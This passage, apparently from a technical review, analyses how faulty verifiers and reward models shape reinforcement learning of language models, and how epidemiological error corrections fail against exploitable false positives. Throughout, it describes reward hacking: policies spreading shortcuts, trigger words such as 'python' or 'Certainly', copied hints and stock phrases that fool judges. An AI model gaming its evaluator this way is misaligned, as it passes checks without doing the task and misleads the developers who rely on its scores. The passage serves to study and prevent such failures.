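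The theory can also fail in the other direction. It predicts no improvement at $J = 0$, but completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why this model improved. The training method may amplify useful habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Either way, a rising test score does not prove that the evaluator was informative.

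### A bias that depends on the response

Now let the evaluator overrate some responses and underrate others that are equally good. A bias term $b(y)$ describes this:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid y] = \rho_+ + J\,r^*(y) + b(y)$$

Training follows the gradient of the average observed reward, which is the direction in which small changes to the policy raise it fastest. The gradient now has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] = J\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[b]$$

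Subtracting the group average removes the average bias, but it leaves the differences in bias between responses. The second part of the gradient therefore pushes the policy towards whatever the evaluator overrates.

A simple update rule makes it possible to compare the two parts. The rule, called multiplicative weights, multiplies the probability of each option by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is the option's advantage over the average, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Rad and colleagues derive it as a form of training in which a KL penalty limits each step. For small steps, the averages change by

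$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \approx \eta\,\bigl[J\,\text{Var}(r^*) + \text{Cov}(r^*, b)\bigr]$$

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[b] \approx \eta\,\bigl[\text{Var}(b) + J\,\text{Cov}(r^*, b)\bigr]$$

with variances and covariances taken over the options as the policy currently uses them. $\text{Var}(b)$ is never negative, so differences in bias always push the average bias up. The covariance is negative when the overrated options are worse than the others. If it is negative enough to outweigh $J\,\text{Var}(r^*)$, the true reward falls.

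Suppose a policy can attempt a task honestly or take a shortcut. An honest attempt succeeds half the time, and the evaluator judges it correctly. The shortcut is always wrong but always accepted, and it initially makes up 1% of responses. The average reward is 0.5 for honest attempts and 1 for the shortcut. With a step size of 0.2, each step multiplies the odds of the shortcut by $e^{0.2 \times 0.5} = e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. The odds start at 1 to 99, so they become even after $\ln(99)/0.1 \approx 46$ steps.

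| Step | Share of shortcuts | Observed reward | True reward | $\rho_+$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 20 | 7% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 46 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 70 | 92% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.04 |

The Youden index $J$ stays positive throughout training, which would guarantee learning if the errors were random. The guarantee fails here because the evaluator rejects bad responses that are failed honest attempts but accepts all those that are shortcuts. A developer who measured $J$ before training would have found the evaluator almost perfect. After 20 steps, the true reward has dropped by less than three points, but the false positive rate has risen more than sixfold.

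The example assumes that the policy cannot get better at honest attempts. If it could make right answers more likely as easily as shortcuts, both would grow at the same rate, since both earn a reward of 1. Together they would replace the failed attempts, and training would end with 98% right answers and 2% shortcuts. A shortcut is therefore most dangerous when the task is hard to learn. The multiplicative rule also makes a rare shortcut spread quickly. Plain gradient steps on a single parameter that sets the preference for the shortcut are much slower at first, because the policy seldom tries the shortcut. With the same step size, the shortcut would need about 1,080 steps to reach half of all responses.

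Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for the true reward to fall, assuming an evaluator that never rejects a good response. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the evaluator accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The true reward is then $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the loss from a worse mix of accepted responses, and the right side is the gain from more acceptances. They also split the growth of $q$ into two effects. One is proportional to $q$ and never negative, so wrong acceptances become easier to reinforce as they spread. The other depends on what the policy's behaviours have in common. If the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour wrong acceptances over right answers, $q$ grows faster. If those changes instead favour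 right answers over wrong acceptances, $q$ can shrink. In the shortcut example the second effect is zero, because a move towards honest attempts raises successes and failures equally.

The share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start can determine whether training raises true reward. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, true reward rose along with observed reward when that share was 10%. True reward rose and then fell when the share was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the checker accepted copies of the hint. Over 20 rounds of training, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The researchers had taught the model to copy the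 hint before these rounds began, so the experiment shows how a known shortcut spreads but not how a policy discovers one.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

The most detailed comparison of error patterns is the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. The checker was exact apart from the planted fault. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems when sampled as in training. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that the trained models solved per attempt.

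| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

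Random errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning, though OLMo finished 13 points short when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random. Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English, and so began with a false negative rate near 100%, only delayed learning longer.

Training plateaued both when the checker tolerated near misses and when it had the "Certainly" fault. Under the "Certainly" fault, the models put the word at the start of mostly correct working, and the checker soon accepted nearly everything, which left no differences in score to learn from. The Qwen model kept its ability to solve the problems but was less reliable on a single attempt than the model trained with the exact checker. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 90.0% of them, compared with 91.0% for the other model.

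The "python" fault made training collapse. The models stopped doing the arithmetic and wrote what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, rather than just inserting the word into a normal answer.

To predict which faults cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. Let $S_t$ be the responses that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ the advantage of response $y$ according to the exact checker. Then

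$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. Multiplied by the trigger's frequency, $C(t)$ is roughly the covariance of the trigger with true reward, the quantity that determined whether bias lowers true reward in the equations above. The researchers measured it for 51 three-word phrases, each present in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses before training, and then trained one model per phrase with a checker that accepted any response containing it. Four of them show the pattern:

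| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage were part of good working, so they spread with right answers until the checker accepted everything and training stalled. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat those instead of answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same negative conditional advantage as "Reason step by" but was about half as common. It died out as the model learned to do the sums, and training ended near the normal level. In a separate run, a model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that fault did no harm.

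The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted 80% of the time instead of always, learning was much slower, but neither model collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger. This is consistent with the shortcut example, in which a shortcut accepted half the time is worth less than an honest attempt once honest attempts succeed more than half the time.

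A checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much harm it did. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance of the checker that accepted near misses, so that it accepted them only above the right answer or only below it. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its initial false positive rate was lower, but it did more harm, especially to OLMo. The researchers suggest that the model learned from the one-sided range to overestimate or underestimate. The right answer is the safest number to aim for when it lies in the middle of the accepted range. One-sided tolerance puts it at the edge, so a model that is unsure of its arithmetic does better by aiming further inside the range.

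The main outcomes held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Occasionally using an exact checker prevented some of the damage, as a later section describes. But these results come from a single task with artificial faults, most of them perfectly consistent. Real evaluators have several weaknesses at once, and perhaps none of them is as easy to learn.

### Evidence beyond arithmetic

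In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used faults closer to those of real evaluators. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. The rules depended on ten features, so a program could calculate exactly which features had determined each decision and score every explanation correctly. One faulty evaluator checked only whether the features named in the explanation were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize naming irrelevant features, and over 150 steps the model began to name more of them. Observed reward reached 0.94 while true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward raised true reward to 0.87.

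Another evaluator in the same experiment used an outdated set of rules. Its scores were far too low, but it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and the trained model was about as good as one trained with the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured each evaluator's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. For the same selection error, and allowing for steps that produced no update, evaluators that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. This fits the equations above, because overrating gives the policy something to move towards, while underrating mostly wastes good responses. When they repeated the work with different software and models, overrating was again worse, but the losses were much smaller. The loss from the evaluator that ignored irrelevant features fell from 0.22 in the original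 runs to between 0.02 and 0.10 in the repeats.

Errors that occur naturally can do even less harm than errors planted on purpose. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks, once with the tasks' original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The original tests are weak and accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors are not random. These errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points. But after 400 steps, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than the model trained with the larger set, and the data ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Wrong acceptances did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs.

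A plausible reason is that each gap in the tests helps only on its own task, so training has no general habit to reinforce. The extra tests also had faults, and in an audit only 48% of the supposed false positives were really wrong. Zhang found a similar pattern in two other model families, but all the models were small, and the result may not hold for stronger models or longer training.

Across their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that the kind of error affects training more than how often it occurs. Random errors usually just delay learning, whereas false positives that the policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm. For example, when researchers replaced correct answer keys with a model's own mistakes, performance fell by 1.5 points on average with 10% of the keys wrong, and by 9.8 points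 with all of them wrong.

Some of the worst collapses involved judge models. Many judges can be led to approve a response by features unrelated to its content. In one study, 94% of a policy's outputs eventually consisted of a stock phrase that its judge accepted. In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs with the same judge, so chance also affects whether a policy finds such a weakness. More accurate judges tend to give better results. In one comparison, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

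The evidence for these conclusions is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results each come from a single run. Some Qwen models had probably also seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 55% of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 4%. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare the direction of effects across studies, not their size.

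### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had earlier observed the same rise and fall with reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they treated a large "gold" reward model's preferences as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on the results. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

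In both cases, the gold score first rose and later fell as optimisation continued. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gold score is highest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and optimisation beyond that point makes the responses worse. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. A KL penalty worked like stopping early: it kept the policy from moving as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

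Random error cannot explain the decline. Suppose that the observed score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that both follow a normal distribution. Among responses with observed score $\hat x$, the average true score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \bigl(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is always positive, so selecting for a higher observed score also raises the true score, but by a smaller amount than it appears to. Because the gold score fell instead, Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model had learned from. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This bias depends on the response, like $b(y)$ above.

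The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). More recent work asks how far optimisation can safely go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

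$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They proved this in a simplified model and confirmed the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula implies that $K$ should grow only with the logarithm of $M$. It also makes better feedback expensive, because doubling a gain limited by data would require raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power.

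A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set only loosely predicts the quality of the resulting policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the ground truth for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

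## Correcting with known error rates

Since the 1970s, epidemiologists have had formulas for correcting a test's results when they know how often the test is wrong. Researchers have recently adapted these formulas to reinforcement learning. The formulas work well when errors are random, but when errors depend on the agent's actions, a correction can give the right average reward and still favour the wrong behaviour.

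### Three corrections from epidemiology

The simplest correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, published in 1978. If the evaluator's errors depend only on the truth, the share of responses it accepts is $\rho_+ + J \times$ (true share of good responses). Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{estimated true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \rho_+}{J}$$

The evaluator in the first table accepts 48% of responses, with $\rho_+ = 0.2$ and $J = 0.7$, so the estimate is (0.48 − 0.2)/0.7 = 40%, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this formula for language models that grade other models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimate's sampling error, assuming $J$ is not zero.

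The corrected estimate becomes unreliable well before $J$ reaches zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that its variance grows as $1/J^2$. If chance shifts the observed share by one point, the estimate shifts by 1.4 points when $J$ is 0.7 and by ten points when $J$ is 0.1. When $J$ is small, the corrected figure can therefore be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one.

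The formula also assumes that the error rates, which usually come from a separate set of checked cases, apply to the cases at hand. This matters most in comparisons. If two groups share one pair of rates, $\rho_+$ cancels and the corrected difference is just the reported difference divided by $J$. In the salt trial with equal error rates, this turns the reported 14 points back into the true 20. In the version where coaching reversed the effect, the reported difference was +11 points and the true one −10. Correcting both groups with the uncoached group's rates gives 11/0.7, or about +16 points, which is worse than no correction. In the notation used for that trial, the corrected difference is

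$$D + \frac{\Delta\text{Se}\cdot p_1 + \Delta\rho_+\,(1-p_1)}{J_0}$$

so dividing by $J_0$ restores the true difference $D$ but magnifies the bias from unequal error rates. Fiedler found the same failure in real data. On a set of biology questions, the $J$ of each of two judges was about 0.3 lower for one model's answers than for another's, and a comparison corrected with shared rates confidently favoured the less accurate model.

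The matrix method handles counts instead of shares. It writes the evaluator's verdicts as the true counts multiplied by a table of error rates:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{accepted}\\ \text{rejected}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1-\rho_- & \rho_+\\ \rho_- & 1-\rho_+\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\text{good}\\ \text{bad}\end{pmatrix}$$

Inverting the matrix recovers the true counts. For the good responses this gives

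$$\text{good} = \frac{(1-\rho_+)\cdot\text{accepted} - \rho_+\cdot\text{rejected}}{J}$$

With 480 acceptances and 520 rejections, the result is (384 − 104)/0.7 = 400, the same answer as before. According to *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* (Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi, 2013), Barron introduced the method in 1977 for non-differential error, using one matrix for all groups. Greenland and Kleinbaum extended it to differential error by giving each group its own matrix. They were correcting errors in exposure among the sick and the healthy, but the algebra is the same for errors in outcome among the treated and the untreated. In the reversed salt trial, separate rates give (0.66 − 0.5)/0.4 = 40% for the coached group and (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 50% for the uncoached group, which recovers the true difference of −10 points.

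Marshall's method of 1990, also called the inverse matrix method, uses predictive values and needs no division by $J$:

$$\text{good} = \text{PPV}\cdot\text{accepted} + (1-\text{NPV})\cdot\text{rejected}$$

In the first table this is 360 + 40 = 400. Nouri and colleagues found it more precise than the matrix method in all their simulations. But predictive values depend on how common good responses are, so two groups generally need separate values even when the evaluator has the same error rates in both.

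All three methods treat the error rates as exact, although they are estimates. Burstyn and Luta (2025), in *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, reanalysed a study of night work and breast cancer that had compared 2,025 women's own reports with payroll records. The original correction used fixed error rates and gave an odds ratio of 1.05 (1 means no association), with a 95% interval of 0.95 to 1.16. Allowing for uncertainty in the rates changed the estimate to 0.98 and widened the interval to 0.30 to 1.71. Even with a validation study that would be large by the standards of AI training, the corrected result did not show whether night work was associated with higher or lower odds of breast cancer.

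### Correcting the reward

The backward correction applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each reward, replacing $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r = \frac{\hat r - \rho_+}{J}$$

With the rates from the first table, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. A good response, accepted 90% of the time, averages 1, and a bad one, accepted 20% of the time, averages 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, though not for any single response. It varies widely when $J$ is small. For example, with $\rho_+ = 0.5$ and $\rho_- = 0.4$, every acceptance is worth +5 and every rejection −5.

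Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this correction together with a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate. The forward correction weights each response's contribution to the update so that the average update points the right way. Weights of $\rho_-$ for an accepted response and $-(1-\rho_-)$ for a rejected one have this property. The average weight is then

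$$\text{good: } (1-\rho_-)\rho_- - \rho_-(1-\rho_-) = 0, \qquad \text{bad: } \rho_+\rho_- - (1-\rho_+)(1-\rho_-) = -J$$

Training lowers the probability of bad responses, and good responses gain the probability that the bad ones lose. The false positive rate affects only how fast this happens. The forward version doesn't divide by $J$, so its weights stay small even with a poor evaluator. Cai and colleagues report that it learned faster and remained stable under heavier noise.

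They estimate the false negative rate, $\rho_-$, during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi put the share rechecked at about 10%. Rechecking shows how many rejections were mistaken. Calculating $\rho_-$ also requires the number of correct answers the checker accepted, but rule-based mathematics checkers accept so few wrong answers that the total number of acceptances is a good substitute. When the researchers made the checker reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary checkers, it scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the rule-based reward.

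*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) uses the backward correction with reward models that grade answers as right or wrong. In the usual training method, subtracting the group average cancels $\rho_+$ and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $J$, so the correction has no effect. The paper therefore either omits the division or divides by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards.

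To measure the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers in mathematics and inserting bugs in code. They used a single pair of rates throughout training. The table gives the results without the division, first for school mathematics and then, in the last two rows, for programming.

| Reward model | $\rho_+$ | $\rho_-$ | Policy | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
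|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 23.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 23.3% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

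The correction helped in every case, but another result from El Mansouri and colleagues is a reason for caution about the smaller gains. They also tried the backward correction while dividing by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. By their algebra, this makes the same updates as no correction, but accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without correction, for one reward model, and 73.1%, compared with 72.4%, for the other. They take the drop as evidence that a correction must also adjust the divisor. A simpler reading is that two runs of the same method can differ by nearly four points, which is more than several of the gains in the table.

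Some of the correction's effect may come from rescaling the reward. When the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, the correction simply multiplies it by $1/J$, which is 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. Because the training objective also contains a KL penalty, enlarging the reward has the same effect as weakening the penalty and taking larger steps. This is worth doing when random errors have weakened the reward, but a developer could make the same adjustment without measuring any error rate. The rescaling may also explain why, in a test with artificial noise of $\rho_+ = 0.1$ and $\rho_- = 0.2$, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0% while the same model trained on perfect rewards reached 65.7%.

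Error rates measured on spoiled answers, in which somebody changed a number, may not hold during training. A policy's own mistakes may follow from coherent reasoning, and judges miss more mistakes of that kind. AceMath-7B-RM's 2% false positive rate could therefore be much higher on answers that the policy writes.

### Why one pair of rates cannot remove a shortcut

The backward correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another constant. For any two behaviours, $s$ and $h$,

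$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid h] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid h]}{J}$$

If $J$ is positive, the behaviour that scored higher before the correction still scores higher after it. The ranking changes only when $J$ is negative, in which case the correction rightly reverses it.

In the earlier shortcut example, honest attempts succeed half the time and the shortcut is always wrong but always accepted. By step 46 the shortcut makes up half of all responses. A developer could then correct the rewards using either the error rates from before training ($\rho_+ = 0.02$, $J = 0.98$) or the current ones ($\rho_+ = 0.67$, $J = 0.33$).

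| Reward | Honest attempt | Shortcut | Average | Shortcut's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Observed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| Corrected with initial rates | 0.49 | 1 | 0.745 | +0.51 |
| Corrected with current rates | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | +1.5 |

Correcting with the initial rates changes little, because they describe a policy that almost never took the shortcut. Correcting with the current rates triples the shortcut's advantage, so under the multiplicative update rule the odds of the shortcut would grow by 35% per step instead of 11%. It also gives exactly the right average, so a developer who tracked only the average would conclude that the correction worked. Updating the rates as training continues increases the shortcut's advantage further, because $J$ keeps falling. By step 70 the correction would multiply that advantage by more than twenty.

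All the shortcuts get through and none of the failed honest attempts do, but with the current rates, the correction assumes that two in three bad responses of either kind get through. It therefore gives shortcuts too much credit and honest attempts too little. The average still comes out right because the two errors cancel at this mix of behaviours.

The forward correction has the same limit. The weights given above equal the observed reward minus a constant, $\hat r - (1-\rho_-)$, so the shortcut keeps its advantage of 0.5. Letting error rates vary from question to question, as the theory of El Mansouri and colleagues allows, doesn't help either if the honest attempt and the shortcut answer the same question.

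In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on school mathematics to compare two faulty checkers. When 10% of verdicts flipped at random, the model kept 91% of the normal improvement in one run and 106% in another, without any correction. When the checker looked only at the format of the answer, the model kept 30% and 16%, although 97% of its answers had the right format.

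Hou's figures for the untrained model imply that the format checker accepted essentially all right answers and about 93% of wrong ones, so $J$ was roughly 0.07. The backward correction would have multiplied every difference in reward by about 14. It would have rewarded good formatting far more strongly, but still given right and wrong answers in that format the same score.

### Separate rates for each behaviour

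A correction can change the ranking only if it treats different behaviours differently. The matrix method with separate error rates does this if each behaviour $k$ takes the place of a treatment group:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\hat r - \rho_{+,k}}{J_k}$$

In the earlier example, confident and plain answers are each right half the time. The evaluator accepts 90% of right answers in both styles, but it accepts 50% of wrong answers in the confident style and 20% in the plain one. Before correction, the average is therefore 0.70 for confident answers and 0.55 for plain ones. The corrected averages are (0.70 − 0.50)/0.4 = 0.5 for confident answers and (0.55 − 0.20)/0.7 = 0.5 for plain ones, so training no longer favours the confident style.

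The formula breaks down for the shortcut. The evaluator accepts every shortcut, so $\rho_{+,k}$ is 1. No shortcut is ever correct, so there are no cases from which to estimate $\rho_{-,k}$. If the evaluator would also accept a correct one, $J_k$ is zero and the corrected reward is 0/0. A policy that finds an exploitable false positive tends to end up in this situation.

Predictive values still work in this case. The reward for an accepted response becomes $\text{PPV}_k$, the share of accepted responses of its kind that are truly good, and the reward for a rejected one becomes $1 - \text{NPV}_k$. Every accepted shortcut then gets a reward of 0. Honest attempts get 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected, and average 0.5, so training moves away from the shortcut.

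But the evaluator contributes nothing to the zero. If it accepts every response of a certain kind, $\text{PPV}_k$ is simply the average true reward of that kind, and the only way to learn it is to look at gold labels. More generally, both predictive values come from the same quantity,

$$P(r^* = 1 \mid \hat r,\, k)$$

which is the chance that a response is good, given the verdict and the behaviour. Estimating it from gold labels amounts to training a new reward model, with the old evaluator's verdict as one of its inputs. How well it works depends on how many gold labels there are and on which responses they cover.

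Predictive values also go out of date when the policy improves. When half of the confident answers are right, $\text{PPV}$ is 64% and $1-\text{NPV}$ is 17%. If the policy improves until 80% of its confident answers are right, the evaluator accepts 82% of them, and the old predictive values give an average reward of 0.64 × 0.82 + 0.17 × 0.18 = 0.56 instead of 0.80. The matrix method still gives (0.82 − 0.50)/0.4 = 0.80, as long as the evaluator's error rates for confident answers have not changed. A developer therefore has to choose between the matrix method, which fails when the evaluator accepts everything, and predictive values, which undervalue progress unless somebody keeps collecting gold labels.

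*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses predictive values only to decide which verdicts to trust. For some evaluators, nearly every rejection is correct but many acceptances are wrong. This is true of a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems, although it catches only 9% to 13% of its mistakes. Public tests for programs catch 82% to 91%. Learning from rejections alone avoids directly rewarding wrong answers. But its simplest form gives accepted responses 0 and rejected ones −1, which is again the observed reward minus a constant. In the shortcut example, honest attempts would average −0.5 and the shortcut 0, so the shortcut would still spread.

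### Wrong labels that match the model's mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) provides the most direct test of a correction when its assumptions don't hold. Earlier work had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the keys from one such study with a stronger model and by hand, and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. As mentioned earlier, accuracy in this experiment fell as the share of wrong keys grew. Training on only wrong keys worked no better than rewarding format alone.

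They then trained with half of the keys wrong and gave the forward correction the true noise rates, which no developer would normally have. It did no better than uncorrected training. The forward correction and the four other improved training methods they tried all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct keys.

The wrong keys were mistakes that the same model had made earlier, so they matched answers it already tended to give. Such a key has the same effect as a wrong majority answer. The checker rejects every right answer and accepts a common mistake, so $J$ for that question is negative. For a question with a right key, $J$ is 1. A correction would have to reverse the rewards only for questions with wrong keys, but one based on a single false negative rate adjusts every question in the same way. Identifying the questions with wrong keys would require knowing the right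 answers.

The model also learns these keys easily. When all the keys were wrong, its average reward was 149% higher than with right keys, and its outputs were less varied, with 9% lower entropy. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, because the model is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make and has less incentive to try anything else.

They found a similar problem with human errors. The task was to turn questions into database queries, and 372 of the 600 training examples they sampled had faulty answers, which they repaired by hand. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the faulty examples without correction than when trained on the repaired ones. With the forward correction, which adjusts for the average error rate, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points, and one model did clearly worse than it had without the correction.

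Supporters of these corrections can answer that many real errors fit the assumption better than a model's own mistakes do. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, and the most common causes of these wrong rejections were language, formatting and notation. Such errors depend on how the model writes, so they are not random. But Egashira and colleagues found that systematic rejections affect training much as random noise does, and Cai and colleagues achieved their largest gain against rejections that depended on format.

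If a checker rejects right answers in one format, the policy can still earn full reward by giving right answers in another. The behaviour with the highest observed reward is therefore also good by the true reward, and a linear correction only has to restore the strength of a signal that already favours good behaviour. This reasoning does not extend to false positives that the policy can trigger, where the highest-scoring behaviour is a bad one. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested either correction against such false positives.

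## Validation substudies: what a sample of true labels can recover

Every correction in the previous section needs error rates or predictive values, and epidemiologists usually get them from a validation substudy. They take the ordinary measurement on everyone in a study and a better but more expensive one on a subset. For an agent, the ordinary measurement is the evaluator's verdict and the better one is a gold label, such as a careful expert review. The simplest case is a policy that has stopped changing, because a random sample of its responses then stays representative.

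### Samples from inside and outside the study

Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, call a validation sample internal if it is drawn from the study's participants and external if it consists of other people. Either kind is useful only if it is transportable, meaning that the ordinary measurement has the same relation to the truth in the sample as in the full study. Transportability is a reasonable assumption for a random internal sample. The assumption can fail for an external sample, or for an internal one that researchers chose for convenience, if the error varies with a characteristic that is more common in the sample than in the study.

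Diet questionnaires often fail this test. Because populations eat different foods, a questionnaire developed for one does not readily work in another, according to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*. Many of the studies it reviewed therefore validated their questionnaire on a subset of their own participants.

Evaluations of AI systems often borrow error rates from elsewhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether items from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model's sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%) were measured on 164 pairs of items, then used to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs in which both reviewers were human, but the 164 checked pairs did not. The paper calls this transfer of error rates plausible but untested.

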